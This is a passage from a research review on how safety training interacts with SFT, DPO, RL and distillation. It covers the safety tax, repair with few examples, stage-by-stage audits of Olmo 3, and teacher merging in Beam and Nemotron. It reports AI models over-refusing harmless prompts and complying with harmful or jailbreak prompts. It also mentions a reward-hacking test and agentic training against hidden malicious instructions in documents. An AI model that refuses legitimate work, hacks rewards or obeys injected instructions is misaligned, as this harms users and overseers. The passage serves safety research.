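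General safety data can also miss the behaviour that later training damages. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of sensible advice, such as keeping research data or sharing it with colleagues. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, while results on general alignment tests barely changed. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but examples about privacy substantially reduced the problem. A developer using replay would have had to anticipate this failure, whereas a developer who repairs the model afterwards can wait until testing finds it.

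### What repair costs a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen 32B instruct model, with five epochs of SFT on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. One had direct refusals, each preceded by the same short piece of reasoning. The other was a sample of SafeChain, with long reasoning about each request.

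| Model | Unsafe rate | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| After repair with direct refusals | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |
| After repair with SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |

AIME24 and MATH500 are maths tests, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. They may have taught it to cut its reasoning short on all questions. The refusals and the safety test also both came from BeaverTails, which could exaggerate the refusals' safety advantage. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but left the model unsafe on nearly a third of requests. On another reasoning model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by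 eight points and didn't improve safety.

This kind of repair does nothing to protect reasoning, because the SFT data contained no reasoning problems and the loss had no penalty for moving away from the reasoning model. According to the theory of training in stages, a safety stage with such a penalty would keep the earlier reward for reasoning.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, got a much better result with the same number of examples. They collected 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek R1 reason about each one with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. They kept only the 2,368 responses that GPT-4o gave full marks for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning, then cut these to 1,000, balanced across topics and sources. After SFT on this data, the share of safe responses from five models distilled from R1 rose by an average of 40 percentage points. Their average reasoning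 score fell by only 1.1 points, and the changes ranged from a loss of 3.0 for the 7B model to a gain of 1.3 for the 32B model.

*Beyond SFT* suggests that the match between the data and the models may explain part of the difference, since both came from R1. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with SafeChain, whose responses also came from an R1 model. Training on SafeChain lowered an R1-distilled model's GPQA score by one point, but lowered the scores of s1.1 and LIMO by seven and eight points, respectively. Wang and colleagues also used a fifth of Huang and colleagues' learning rate, and neither team tested how much the learning rate mattered.

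STAR-1 caused a larger increase in over-refusal. Two of the repaired models answered only 68.9% of XSTest's safe prompts on average. Adding harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.0% to 90.3%.

Later methods try to reduce the safety tax by changing the repair procedure. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) starts with a short SFT stage on safety reasoning, selects prompts of moderate difficulty, and then uses RL with several verifiable rewards. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training.

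### Choosing repair data from the model's own activity

Repair may need little data because, as Yong and Bach found, many reasoning models still recognise harmful requests. To look for signs of this inside the models, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity how likely it was to refuse. In models with poor safety, this refusal score rose during the reasoning to about the level seen in safer models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. They traced this drop, which they call the refusal cliff, to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

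Switching off heads can harm other abilities, so Yin and colleagues used the cliff to select training data instead. They ranked requests by

$$\text{drop}=I_{\text{reasoning}}-I_{\text{final}}$$

where $I_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the refusal score at its plateau during the reasoning and $I_{\text{final}}$ is the score just before the answer. If the PIN request scored 0.9 and then 0.2, its drop would be 0.7. They trained two R1-distilled models on the 700 WildJailbreak examples with the largest drops and compared them with models trained on other selections. Attack success in the table is on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

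| Repair data | Examples | Attack success, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 7B | Attack success, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 19.0% | 42.7% |
| Full dataset | 40,000 | 1.0% | 42.9% | 2.0% | 40.7% |
| Keyword filter | 21,566 | 2.4% | 43.4% | 5.2% | 40.8% |
| Judge model | 5,616 | 1.8% | 43.7% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 6.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% | 41.7% |

The 700 selected examples provided most of the safety gain and lowered MMLU-Pro scores by less than half as much as the full dataset. But the comparison doesn't include 700 random examples, so the smaller drop could come from training on less data. That control would be useful because selected examples did only modestly better than random ones in Pham and colleagues' experiments.

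### Repair with 30 prompts

Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which improve a model by trial and error instead of calculating gradients. In each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and scores their responses. It then moves the weights in the direction of the changes that scored well:

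$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\lambda\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\alpha\,g$$

Here $g$ is the estimated direction of improvement, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly an anchor pulls the weights back towards the starting model. The anchor is similar to a KL penalty but acts on the weights rather than the responses. As in Latif and colleagues' RL runs, a safety prompt was present only during training.

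| Model | Unsafe rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The unsafe rates come from eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts. ESPG brought the rate slightly below the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker was built on, and the trained model solved only one fewer of the 200 maths problems. The first two training runs in the table differed only in the anchor, so the anchor probably helped.

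The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because GRPO generated 19,200 responses and ESPG generated 90,000. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts, 80% of them harmful. Latif and colleagues trained each version only once and used the same model to score training responses and judge the test responses. They had already evaluated earlier exploratory runs on the same 200 test prompts. The reward discouraged needless refusals, but they didn't run a separate over-refusal test such as XSTest.

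### Replay and repair on the same model

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to write database queries and directly compared ways of protecting its safety during or after this training. Their own method is SFT for ten epochs on a single example, which an algorithm chose from 256 candidates. In the example, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant briefly refuses.

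| Method | When | Attack success | Query score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Adding safety data (Lisa) | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Constraining the first tokens | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| Token-level safety signal (STAR-DSS) | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Removing harmful weights (Antidote) | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| Resetting some weights (DirectionAlign) | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
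| SFT on one refusal | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

The single refusal beat Lisa, the replay method, on every measure. A protective method used during training also reached zero, but it took much more computing time. These results are good evidence for one-example repair, but weaker evidence that repair is better than replay in general, since Lisa is only one way to use replay. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal, a likely side effect of repeating one refusal.

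One-example repair worked on other models too. After SFT on dialogue summaries, the repair lowered attack success from 30.9% to zero on Llama 3 8B, from 45.2% to 18.5% on Mistral 7B and from 33.9% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. All three models ended up safer than before SFT and lost almost no performance on summarization. Developers can also use repair without access to the weights. The researchers repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples.

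The experiments on repairing reasoning models didn't test replaying safety data during the reasoning training, so they can't show whether replay would avoid the safety tax. A direct test would compare mixing a set of safety examples into the reasoning data with training on the same set afterwards, using the same total number of steps. It would need to measure reasoning and over-refusal as well as the unsafe rate.

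### Whether late repair is superficial

If training on a single refusal can restore a model's safety, the model may have learned little more than to start its replies with "Sorry". Zhang and colleagues found that safety examples change a model's weights mostly along a few directions, nearly opposite to the changes produced by harmful examples. This helps explain why restoring safety takes so little data, but it also suggests that a little harmful training could undo the repair.

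Jailbreak tests give some evidence against the objection. In the STAR-1 experiments, the average share of safe responses to WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts rose from 55% to 90%. Wang and colleagues describe these prompts as unlike the training data. Yin and colleagues' repaired models also resisted adversarial prompts, but their training examples came from the same collection as those prompts. The main safety tests for the safety tax, one-example repair and ESPG mostly used direct harmful requests, which are easier to refuse.

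Whether these repairs last is harder to judge, because neither Latif and colleagues nor the researchers behind the STAR-1 and refusal-cliff experiments fine-tuned the repaired models again. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) gives indirect evidence from Llama 2 models that went through safety training and then SFT on other tasks. The models stayed safer when there was more safety data and when it was less similar to the data for the later task. Choosing dissimilar safety data still helped when the researchers added other protections during the later SFT. A repair with 30 prompts or one refusal may be enough for a model that won't change again, but a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model has reason to use a larger and more varied set.

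## Measurements of released models stage by stage

Checkpoints published after each training stage show when safety rose or fell in a real pipeline, but they rarely show why, because the data and the objective change together. The developer also chooses which checkpoint to release. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained candidates with different learning rates and amounts of preference data, then chose among them using benchmark scores and informal "vibe tests". Their SFT model for reasoning is a weighted average of two checkpoints. Any of these choices could affect how the model handles the PIN request.

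Identifying which training stage caused a behavior requires comparing models that differ only in that stage, which released checkpoints seldom allow. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one model that were trained on different text in the last part of pretraining and then went through identical SFT and DPO. Any consistent difference between the finished branches must therefore come from pretraining.

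### The Olmo 3 audit

Latif and colleagues, who repaired a small reasoning model with only 30 prompts, also audited twelve 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three come from the Instruct branch, which answers directly, and three from the Think branch, which reasons before answering. The other five, called RL-Zero, were trained with RL directly from the base model.

Each checkpoint gave one response to each of 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, and 436 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response gave substantive harmful help. The last column shows results from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts far more responses as fulfilling the request than Haiku counts as harmful help.

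| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement over the base model was present after SFT, by Haiku's count. DPO then made both branches less safe on every measure. RL made the Think branch safer again but made the Instruct branch slightly less safe on AILuminate.

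Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, the finished Instruct model gave about four more unsafe answers than the SFT version. When Latif and colleagues reran the SFT version with the same settings, its rate was 3.9%, the same as the finished model's. The AILuminate result is more reliable because the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, while the SFT rerun gave 5.4%. Scoring with SORRY-Bench's own judge also showed a large increase. The Instruct branch therefore probably lost some safety after SFT and never recovered it.

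The base model's 39.0% is a poor measure of how dangerous it would be as an assistant. It received the requests as plain text to continue, so it could easily have rambled or written more requests, which the judge would have marked as safe. SFT also taught the model to answer, so the benefit of SFT could be larger than the table suggests.

The finished Think model was less safe than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Other differences between the branches' training could explain the gap, but reasoning before answering can make a model less safe even when its weights don't change. The same audit tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off and on. Turning it on raised the unsafe rate at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model.

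### Safety data at each stage

Ettinger and colleagues report how much safety data each 7B checkpoint had received. The safety prompts in SFT and DPO came from the same three public collections: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 110,295 of 2,152,112 (5.1%) | 89,642 of 2,268,468 (4.0%) |
| DPO | 26,671 of 259,922 (10.3%) | 11,881 of 200,000 (5.9%) |
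| RL | No safety category in 171,950 | No safety category in 104,869 |

The Instruct branch had more safety training than its column shows, because Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT from the Think SFT model to improve general performance. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 8.9% after the first round of SFT and 3.0% after the second. Both rounds included safety data, so the total drop can't be attributed to a single ordinary SFT stage. The second round also taught the model to answer without reasoning, which may also have helped lower the rate.

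The RL data may also contain some safety prompts. Its general chat portion includes 18,955 prompts for Instruct and 7,129 for Think from the SFT data for Tulu 3, an earlier model family from the same institute. Olmo's SFT also reused Tulu 3's safety prompts, so some harmful requests could have entered RL labelled as chat. For chat prompts with a reference answer, a judge model scored each response against that answer. If the reference was a refusal, RL would have rewarded refusing.

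### The developer's own safety scores

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its own safety score for each stage. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* gives 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after RL, the final stage, where higher is safer. The page is for the SFT checkpoint, but its column headed "Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct" is the model after RL. The full report on Olmo 3 gives the same scores and also covers the other models.

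| Model | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B Instruct (3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 32B Think (3.0) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The table has no scores for the base models, so it can't show how much SFT contributed. It also seems to contradict the audit, in which DPO made the 7B Instruct model less safe.

Much of that disagreement comes from how Ettinger and colleagues calculate the score. It averages six tests, two of which give credit for answering harmless requests. One of those two is WildJailbreak, which has both harmful prompts and harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks. The table shows how often each Instruct model refused the harmful prompts and how often it answered the harmless ones.

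| Model and prompts | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, refused harmful prompts | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| 7B, answered harmless prompts | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| 32B, refused harmful prompts | 83.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% |
| 32B, answered harmless prompts | 86.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

DPO made both models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. For the 7B model, the lower score on harmful prompts and the higher score on harmless ones cancelled out in the average. Without the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, its overall score falls at each stage, from 88.9 after SFT to 88.0 after DPO and 85.2 after RL. For the 32B model, refusals of harmful prompts dropped by 32 points, while the published score dropped by only 3.2.

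Some of the lost safety was therefore a side effect of reducing over-refusal, which the audit couldn't detect because it used only harmful requests. A developer might reasonably accept this trade-off for the 7B model, but after DPO the 32B model didn't refuse almost half of the harmful prompts.

Over-refusal doesn't explain the Think branch's results. In Ai2's tests, DPO raised the 7B Think model's refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 23.4% to 27.5% and its safety on HarmBench from 67.8% to 72.7%, but in the audit, the same step raised its unsafe rate on both benchmarks. The two teams used different prompts, judges and sampling settings. Sampling is probably not the main reason for the conflicting results if Think behaves like Instruct, because Latif and colleagues found that the Instruct SFT model's unsafe rate barely changed at temperatures up to 1.0. Familiar test data could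 be part of the reason, since WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supplied training prompts as well as two of Ai2's six tests. Gains on those tests may therefore not carry over to other harmful requests.

### Why preference training may have weakened refusals

The higher unsafe rate after DPO is more likely to come from the responses in the data than from a lack of safety prompts, which made up a larger share of the data in DPO than in SFT. Many of the preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B, and for the Instruct models it wrote them with reasoning turned off. In Ai2's tests, Qwen3 32B in that mode refused only 25.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answered 99.3% of the harmless ones. After DPO, both of the 32B Instruct model's rates were closer to Qwen3's than before.

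Imitation can't be the full explanation, though. On HarmBench, the same Instruct model rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, moving further from Qwen3's 77.3%. The rejected responses matter too, and they often came from a much smaller Qwen model that was probably even less safe.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find what separated preferred responses from rejected ones in the preference data. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found that some pairs favoured complying with unsafe requests.

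A different model, Llama 3.1 8B, was then trained on Olmo's SFT data followed by its preference data. The model's safety score fell after DPO. In one example, the SFT model refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model largely did as asked and added disclaimers. Across all topics, the features that the data favoured were the ones that became more common in the model's responses ($R^2=0.9$).

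The decline also appeared in Llama, so it isn't specific to Olmo's weights. The unsafe pairs are a plausible cause, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the other pairs. The comparison also gives little reason to expect DPO to weaken refusals in general, since DPO on carefully filtered safety pairs has restored refusals in other models.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

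The five RL-Zero models come closer to a controlled comparison than the two main branches. They share a base model and an RL method, and differ mainly in their prompts and rewards. None had SFT, DPO or a safety reward.

| RL data | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mixture of all four kinds | 20.2% | 25.8% |
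| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |

These unsafe rates span 45 points on both benchmarks. Only general chat data made the model clearly less safe than the base model on both. The reward for general chat came largely from a judge that rated response quality, so a thorough answer to a harmful request could have scored well.

The low rate for instruction following doesn't mean that the model learned to refuse. A program rewarded the model for meeting constraints such as a word limit, regardless of what the response said. In a separate run on the Think SFT model, Ettinger and colleagues found that RL on instruction following alone lowered chat quality scores as instruction-following scores rose. A model that writes useless text in the right format will look safe to a judge that counts only help with harmful requests.

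RL can therefore change the unsafe rate a lot without any safety data. But even the lowest rate here was well above the Instruct model's rates of 3.0% and 4.8% after SFT.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

Google DeepMind made a simpler comparison in 2026 with much larger models. Its interpretability team took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, and trained them with SFT on the Gemini data mixture. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the later stages, including RL. There were four kinds of test:

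- The alignment test gave each model a dilemma in a single prompt, adapted from the auditing tool Petri. Another model judged whether it made the wrong choice and whether it seemed to know that it was being tested.
- The safety test measured unsafe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful.
- The reward hacking test asked the model to speed up a program, with a timing script that it wasn't allowed to edit. A judge looked for cheating.
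- The last test used 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio. Automated judges searched the models' reasoning and responses for several kinds of bad behaviour, with many likely false positives.

The SFT-only and production models had very similar results throughout. The team hadn't expected this, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. It now plans to focus more of its safety work on SFT, but cautioned that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

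One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak, in which case removing it would change little, and that the Petri-based test might miss the properties that RL affects. Both objections are reasonable, and the comparison can't rule out either. The second applies less to the safety test, because elsewhere RL has produced very large changes in unsafe responses and over-refusal, including the collapse into near-total refusal with Qwen3Guard's safety-only reward.

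Another reader asked what counts as SFT, since SFT responses can come from context distillation or from a model that has already been through RL, and they pass on some of the benefits of those methods. If Gemini's mixture contains such responses, the result shows that a new model can learn the behaviour through SFT, but not that SFT alone could have first created it. A third question was how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining alone. Answering it would require the same tests on a version without SFT, such as the base model in the Olmo audit.

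The Gemini comparison also covers only the start and end of the later training, so it can't show changes in between that cancel out. In Olmo's Instruct branch, for example, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 3.0% after SFT to 5.3% after DPO, then fell to 3.9% after RL. Testing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have shown an increase of just 0.9 percentage points.

### Room for improvement after supervised fine-tuning

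In both Gemini and the 7B Olmo models, most of the measured safety was already present after SFT. For Olmo, this is partly because of where Ai2 put its safety data. Its RL stage had no safety category, so the audit provides little evidence about what RL designed for safety could have added. Anthropic's Haiku-class models, for instance, became better aligned during RL on tasks that rewarded harmlessness.

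Olmo's larger Think model is a counterexample within the same family. Ettinger and colleagues released it as Olmo 3 after 750 steps of RL, then continued the run on the same data to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The two versions therefore differ mainly in how long they were trained.

| Measure, 32B Think | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's safety score | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
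| Refused harmful WildJailbreak prompts | 17.6% | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Refused "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 16.7% | 15.6% | 20.2% | 54.7% |
| Answered harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

Most of this model's resistance to jailbreaks came from RL. Over-refusal also increased, but by much less. The cause is unclear, but refusals used as reference answers in the chat data and better reasoning about the requests could both have contributed. After 750 steps, the safety score was only 3.5 points higher than before RL, so if Ai2 had stopped there, RL would have seemed to add little.

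## Developers' accounts of where they put safety data

Developers' technical reports describe what a team did and sometimes what followed, but they rarely include a comparison model that didn't receive the same training. The reports show developers handling the order of training in different ways. Meta repeated its safety training in every round, DeepSeek put it last, and by 2026 several developers were training for safety in a separate model.

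### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO. Meta put safety data in both stages, mixing adversarial prompts with borderline ones that only look harmful. It collected new data from its latest models in each round, so it could write safety examples for failures found in the previous round. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to become similarly safe. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that larger preference models handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better.

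DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) describes a harmlessness reward in the last RL stage, alongside rewards for reasoning and helpfulness. The helpfulness reward covered only the final answer, while the harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning before it. Because this stage came last, no later training could erode its safety effects or correct its side effects. R1 scored 63.7% on a test of short factual questions in Chinese. DeepSeek reported that it would have scored over 70% without the safety RL, which had taught it to refuse some of the questions.

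### Beam's alignment teacher

Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two specialist teacher models. The agentic teacher learned coding, science, search and other tool use through a very large RL run. The alignment teacher learned safety, factual accuracy, instruction following and good conversation through its own SFT and RL. Reflection then trained a student model to imitate both.

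Safety data made up 1.62% of the examples and 0.18% of the tokens in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Reflection's alignment teacher. More than half of all the examples were coding, science and terminal tasks shared with the agentic teacher. Reflection built the safety data in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, found prompts that made the model give harmful help or refuse needlessly, and added those prompts to the next version of the data.

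The responses came from a variant of deliberative alignment with one extra step. After a judge discarded the bad responses, a second model rewrote the reasoning in the rest to read as general thinking about safety instead of a recital of the policy. This makes it harder for the trained model to rely on quoting rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning determines the answer.

A small amount of SFT data can be enough if RL then amplifies what it taught. Reflection modelled this process with an equation from population genetics. Let $f$ be the share of responses that show some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Its log-odds $L$ change during RL at the rate

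$$\frac{dL}{dt}\;\approx\;2\,c\,g\,f(1-f),\qquad L=\log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

where $c$ is a constant for the training recipe and $g$ measures how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of responses. If $g$ is positive, the behaviour spreads. If SFT raises a behaviour from 1% of responses to 20%, its log-odds start rising about 16 times as fast in RL.

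Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best reward the model could reach with repeated attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would become more common or disappear when Reflection changed the reward.

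The same equation partly explains the late jump in safety in Olmo's 32B Think model. If $g$ stays constant, extrapolating from the first 750 RL steps with the equation suggests that refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts should reach about 58% by step 2,300. A straight line would give 42%, and the actual figure was 71.7%. Reflection is accordingly more qualified in its view of SFT than Google DeepMind. It agrees that the SFT checkpoint helps predict the finished model's behaviour, but found that RL can dramatically change how common a behaviour is.

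### Five harmful tasks for each harmless one

Reflection gave safety tasks a fixed weight of 5% in the RL mixture for its alignment teacher. There were five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so harmful tasks made up about 4.2% of the mixture and harmless safety tasks about 0.8%. Most safety tasks were single requests. The others included longer conversations, jailbreaks, and tool-use tasks with dangerous actions or hidden malicious instructions. Reflection dropped tasks that the SFT checkpoint already handled reliably.

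A judge model classified each response as answering, refusing or pivoting (steering towards something safe). Refusing and pivoting passed on harmful tasks, but only answering passed on harmless ones. If a user asked for the PIN message, an offer to explain how banks contact customers would pass, but the same offer would fail if the user had asked for a harmless appointment reminder. For jailbreaks, the judge also received the harmful request that the attack was meant to disguise.

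RL raised the rate of refusing or pivoting on harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT checkpoint, and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection saw both changes consistently across its training iterations, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

The five-to-one ratio is an obvious possible cause of the loss of harmless compliance, but there are others. About 3% of the RL mixture trained the teacher to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, and Reflection was concerned that this habit could spread to other tasks, as it did in the experiments by Son and colleagues. Beam's helpfulness reward, by contrast, penalised unwarranted refusals. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed without a run at another ratio.

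In an earlier iteration, Reflection did make one controlled comparison, training alignment teachers with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data with the same recipe. The larger teacher's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, but its pass rate on harmful requests was also 3.1% lower. The right share of safety data therefore seems to depend on model size, as Meta had found with Llama 3, so a mixture chosen using small models may suit a large one poorly.

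### Merging two teachers into one student

Reflection combined the alignment and agentic teachers by on-policy distillation. The loss is essentially the one for on-policy self-distillation, except that one of the two teachers replaces the instructed copy of the model. The alignment teacher is used for all safety prompts and ordinary conversations, and the agentic teacher for maths, coding and search. There is no other reward, so the student's refusals depend on how well it copies the alignment teacher.

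Reflection started the student from the midtrained model, not from either teacher, and first fine-tuned it on both teachers' SFT data and on responses the two teachers generated. After SFT alone, the student didn't match both teachers' performance, and the distillation closed most of the gap. Safety data therefore appeared in the alignment teacher's SFT and RL, the student's SFT, and the distillation.

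During distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%, again in relative terms. The released model refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm. If all these figures come from the same test and each change is relative to the step before, the approximate rates at each step were as follows.

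| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher after SFT | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher after RL | 93% | 74% |
| Student after distillation | 89% | 82% |

The merged model kept about 43% of the alignment teacher's gain in refusals of harmful requests and only 16% of its loss in compliance with harmless ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a developer who cares about both, but the teacher's scores would have been poor predictors of the finished model's. Comparing only the first and last rows would also have hidden most of the changes in scores.

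The drop from 93% to 89% compares the teacher with a student that never had its weights, so calling it safety erosion would be misleading. Reflection doesn't give the student's safety scores before distillation. If they were close to those in the first row, distillation made the student safer, though not as safe as its teacher.

Reflection's in-house safety evaluation may also overstate the effect of the training, because it scores responses in much the same way as the RL judge, with the same three categories and the same rule for passing. Some of the gain in refusals of harmful requests could reflect what that kind of judge counts as a refusal.

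### What separate training avoids and what it adds

A developer that trains safety in a separate model doesn't have to choose whether to put it before or after RL on coding and tool use. Because Beam's alignment and agentic teachers had separate weights, agentic RL couldn't weaken the alignment teacher's refusals, and safety RL couldn't harm the agentic teacher's coding. Each team could also test and revise its own teacher without rerunning the other's training.

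The merge is a form of joint training because it trains on safety prompts and coding prompts in the same stage. It also applies a KL loss to the safety prompts. Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting suggests that this should protect old behaviour better than a penalty computed only on new tasks.

But the student has one set of weights, and what it learns from the agentic teacher about code can still change how it responds to harmful requests. The assignment of prompts to teachers matters as well. Beam's mixed tool-use tasks go to the agentic teacher 60% of the time and to the alignment teacher 40%. For a given context, the token probabilities that minimise the average loss are

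$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{agentic}}^{\,0.6}\;\pi_{\text{alignment}}^{\,0.4}$$

Suppose a user asks an agent with a text-messaging tool to write and send the PIN message, and the student treats this like any other mixed tool-use task. If the alignment teacher would refuse 95% of the time and the agentic teacher 20%, the ideal student would refuse about 59% of the time, assuming refusal is a single choice. If both teachers were exact solutions of the RL objective from the same starting model, with rewards $s$ and $h$, the blend would equal the result of joint training on $0.4s+0.6h$. The assignment probabilities would then act as reward weights, although a developer might choose them with only tool use in mind.

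Reflection reduces this risk by including tool-use tasks in its safety data, which goes only to the alignment teacher. The student's response to harmful requests unlike anything in that data depends on how the student generalises.

Reflection also looked for what it calls split-braining, where the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial cues in the prompt. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes ignored small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. These tasks measured reasoning, not refusal. The same weakness would matter more for safety if a harmful request looked mostly like a coding problem.

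### Other recipes from 2026

Xiaomi had used a similar design in January. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists safety alignment among the domains that had their own RL-trained teachers. A judge scored responses for safety against detailed rubrics, and Xiaomi then distilled the teachers into one student. The table of distillation results has no safety test. On the tests it includes, the student usually came close to the best teacher, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2 during distillation. Distillation can therefore weaken a behaviour the student already had, and a developer would have to test for safety to notice a similar fall there.

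NVIDIA spread safety data across several stages. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes about 135,000 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, a third of them in English and the rest translated into six other languages. A general reinforcement learning stage included safety tasks among many others. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialists, including one for agentic safety, and merged them by distillation.

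In every training task for the agentic safety teacher, a user made a harmless request and the agent had to read a document, such as a support ticket, that contained a hidden malicious instruction. The instruction called for a tool that the user's task didn't need, so a program could check whether the agent had obeyed it, without a judge model. This avoids the judge errors that caused problems in other safety RL, but it only works when the harm is a specific action rather than, for example, a scam message, which is harder for a program to recognise.

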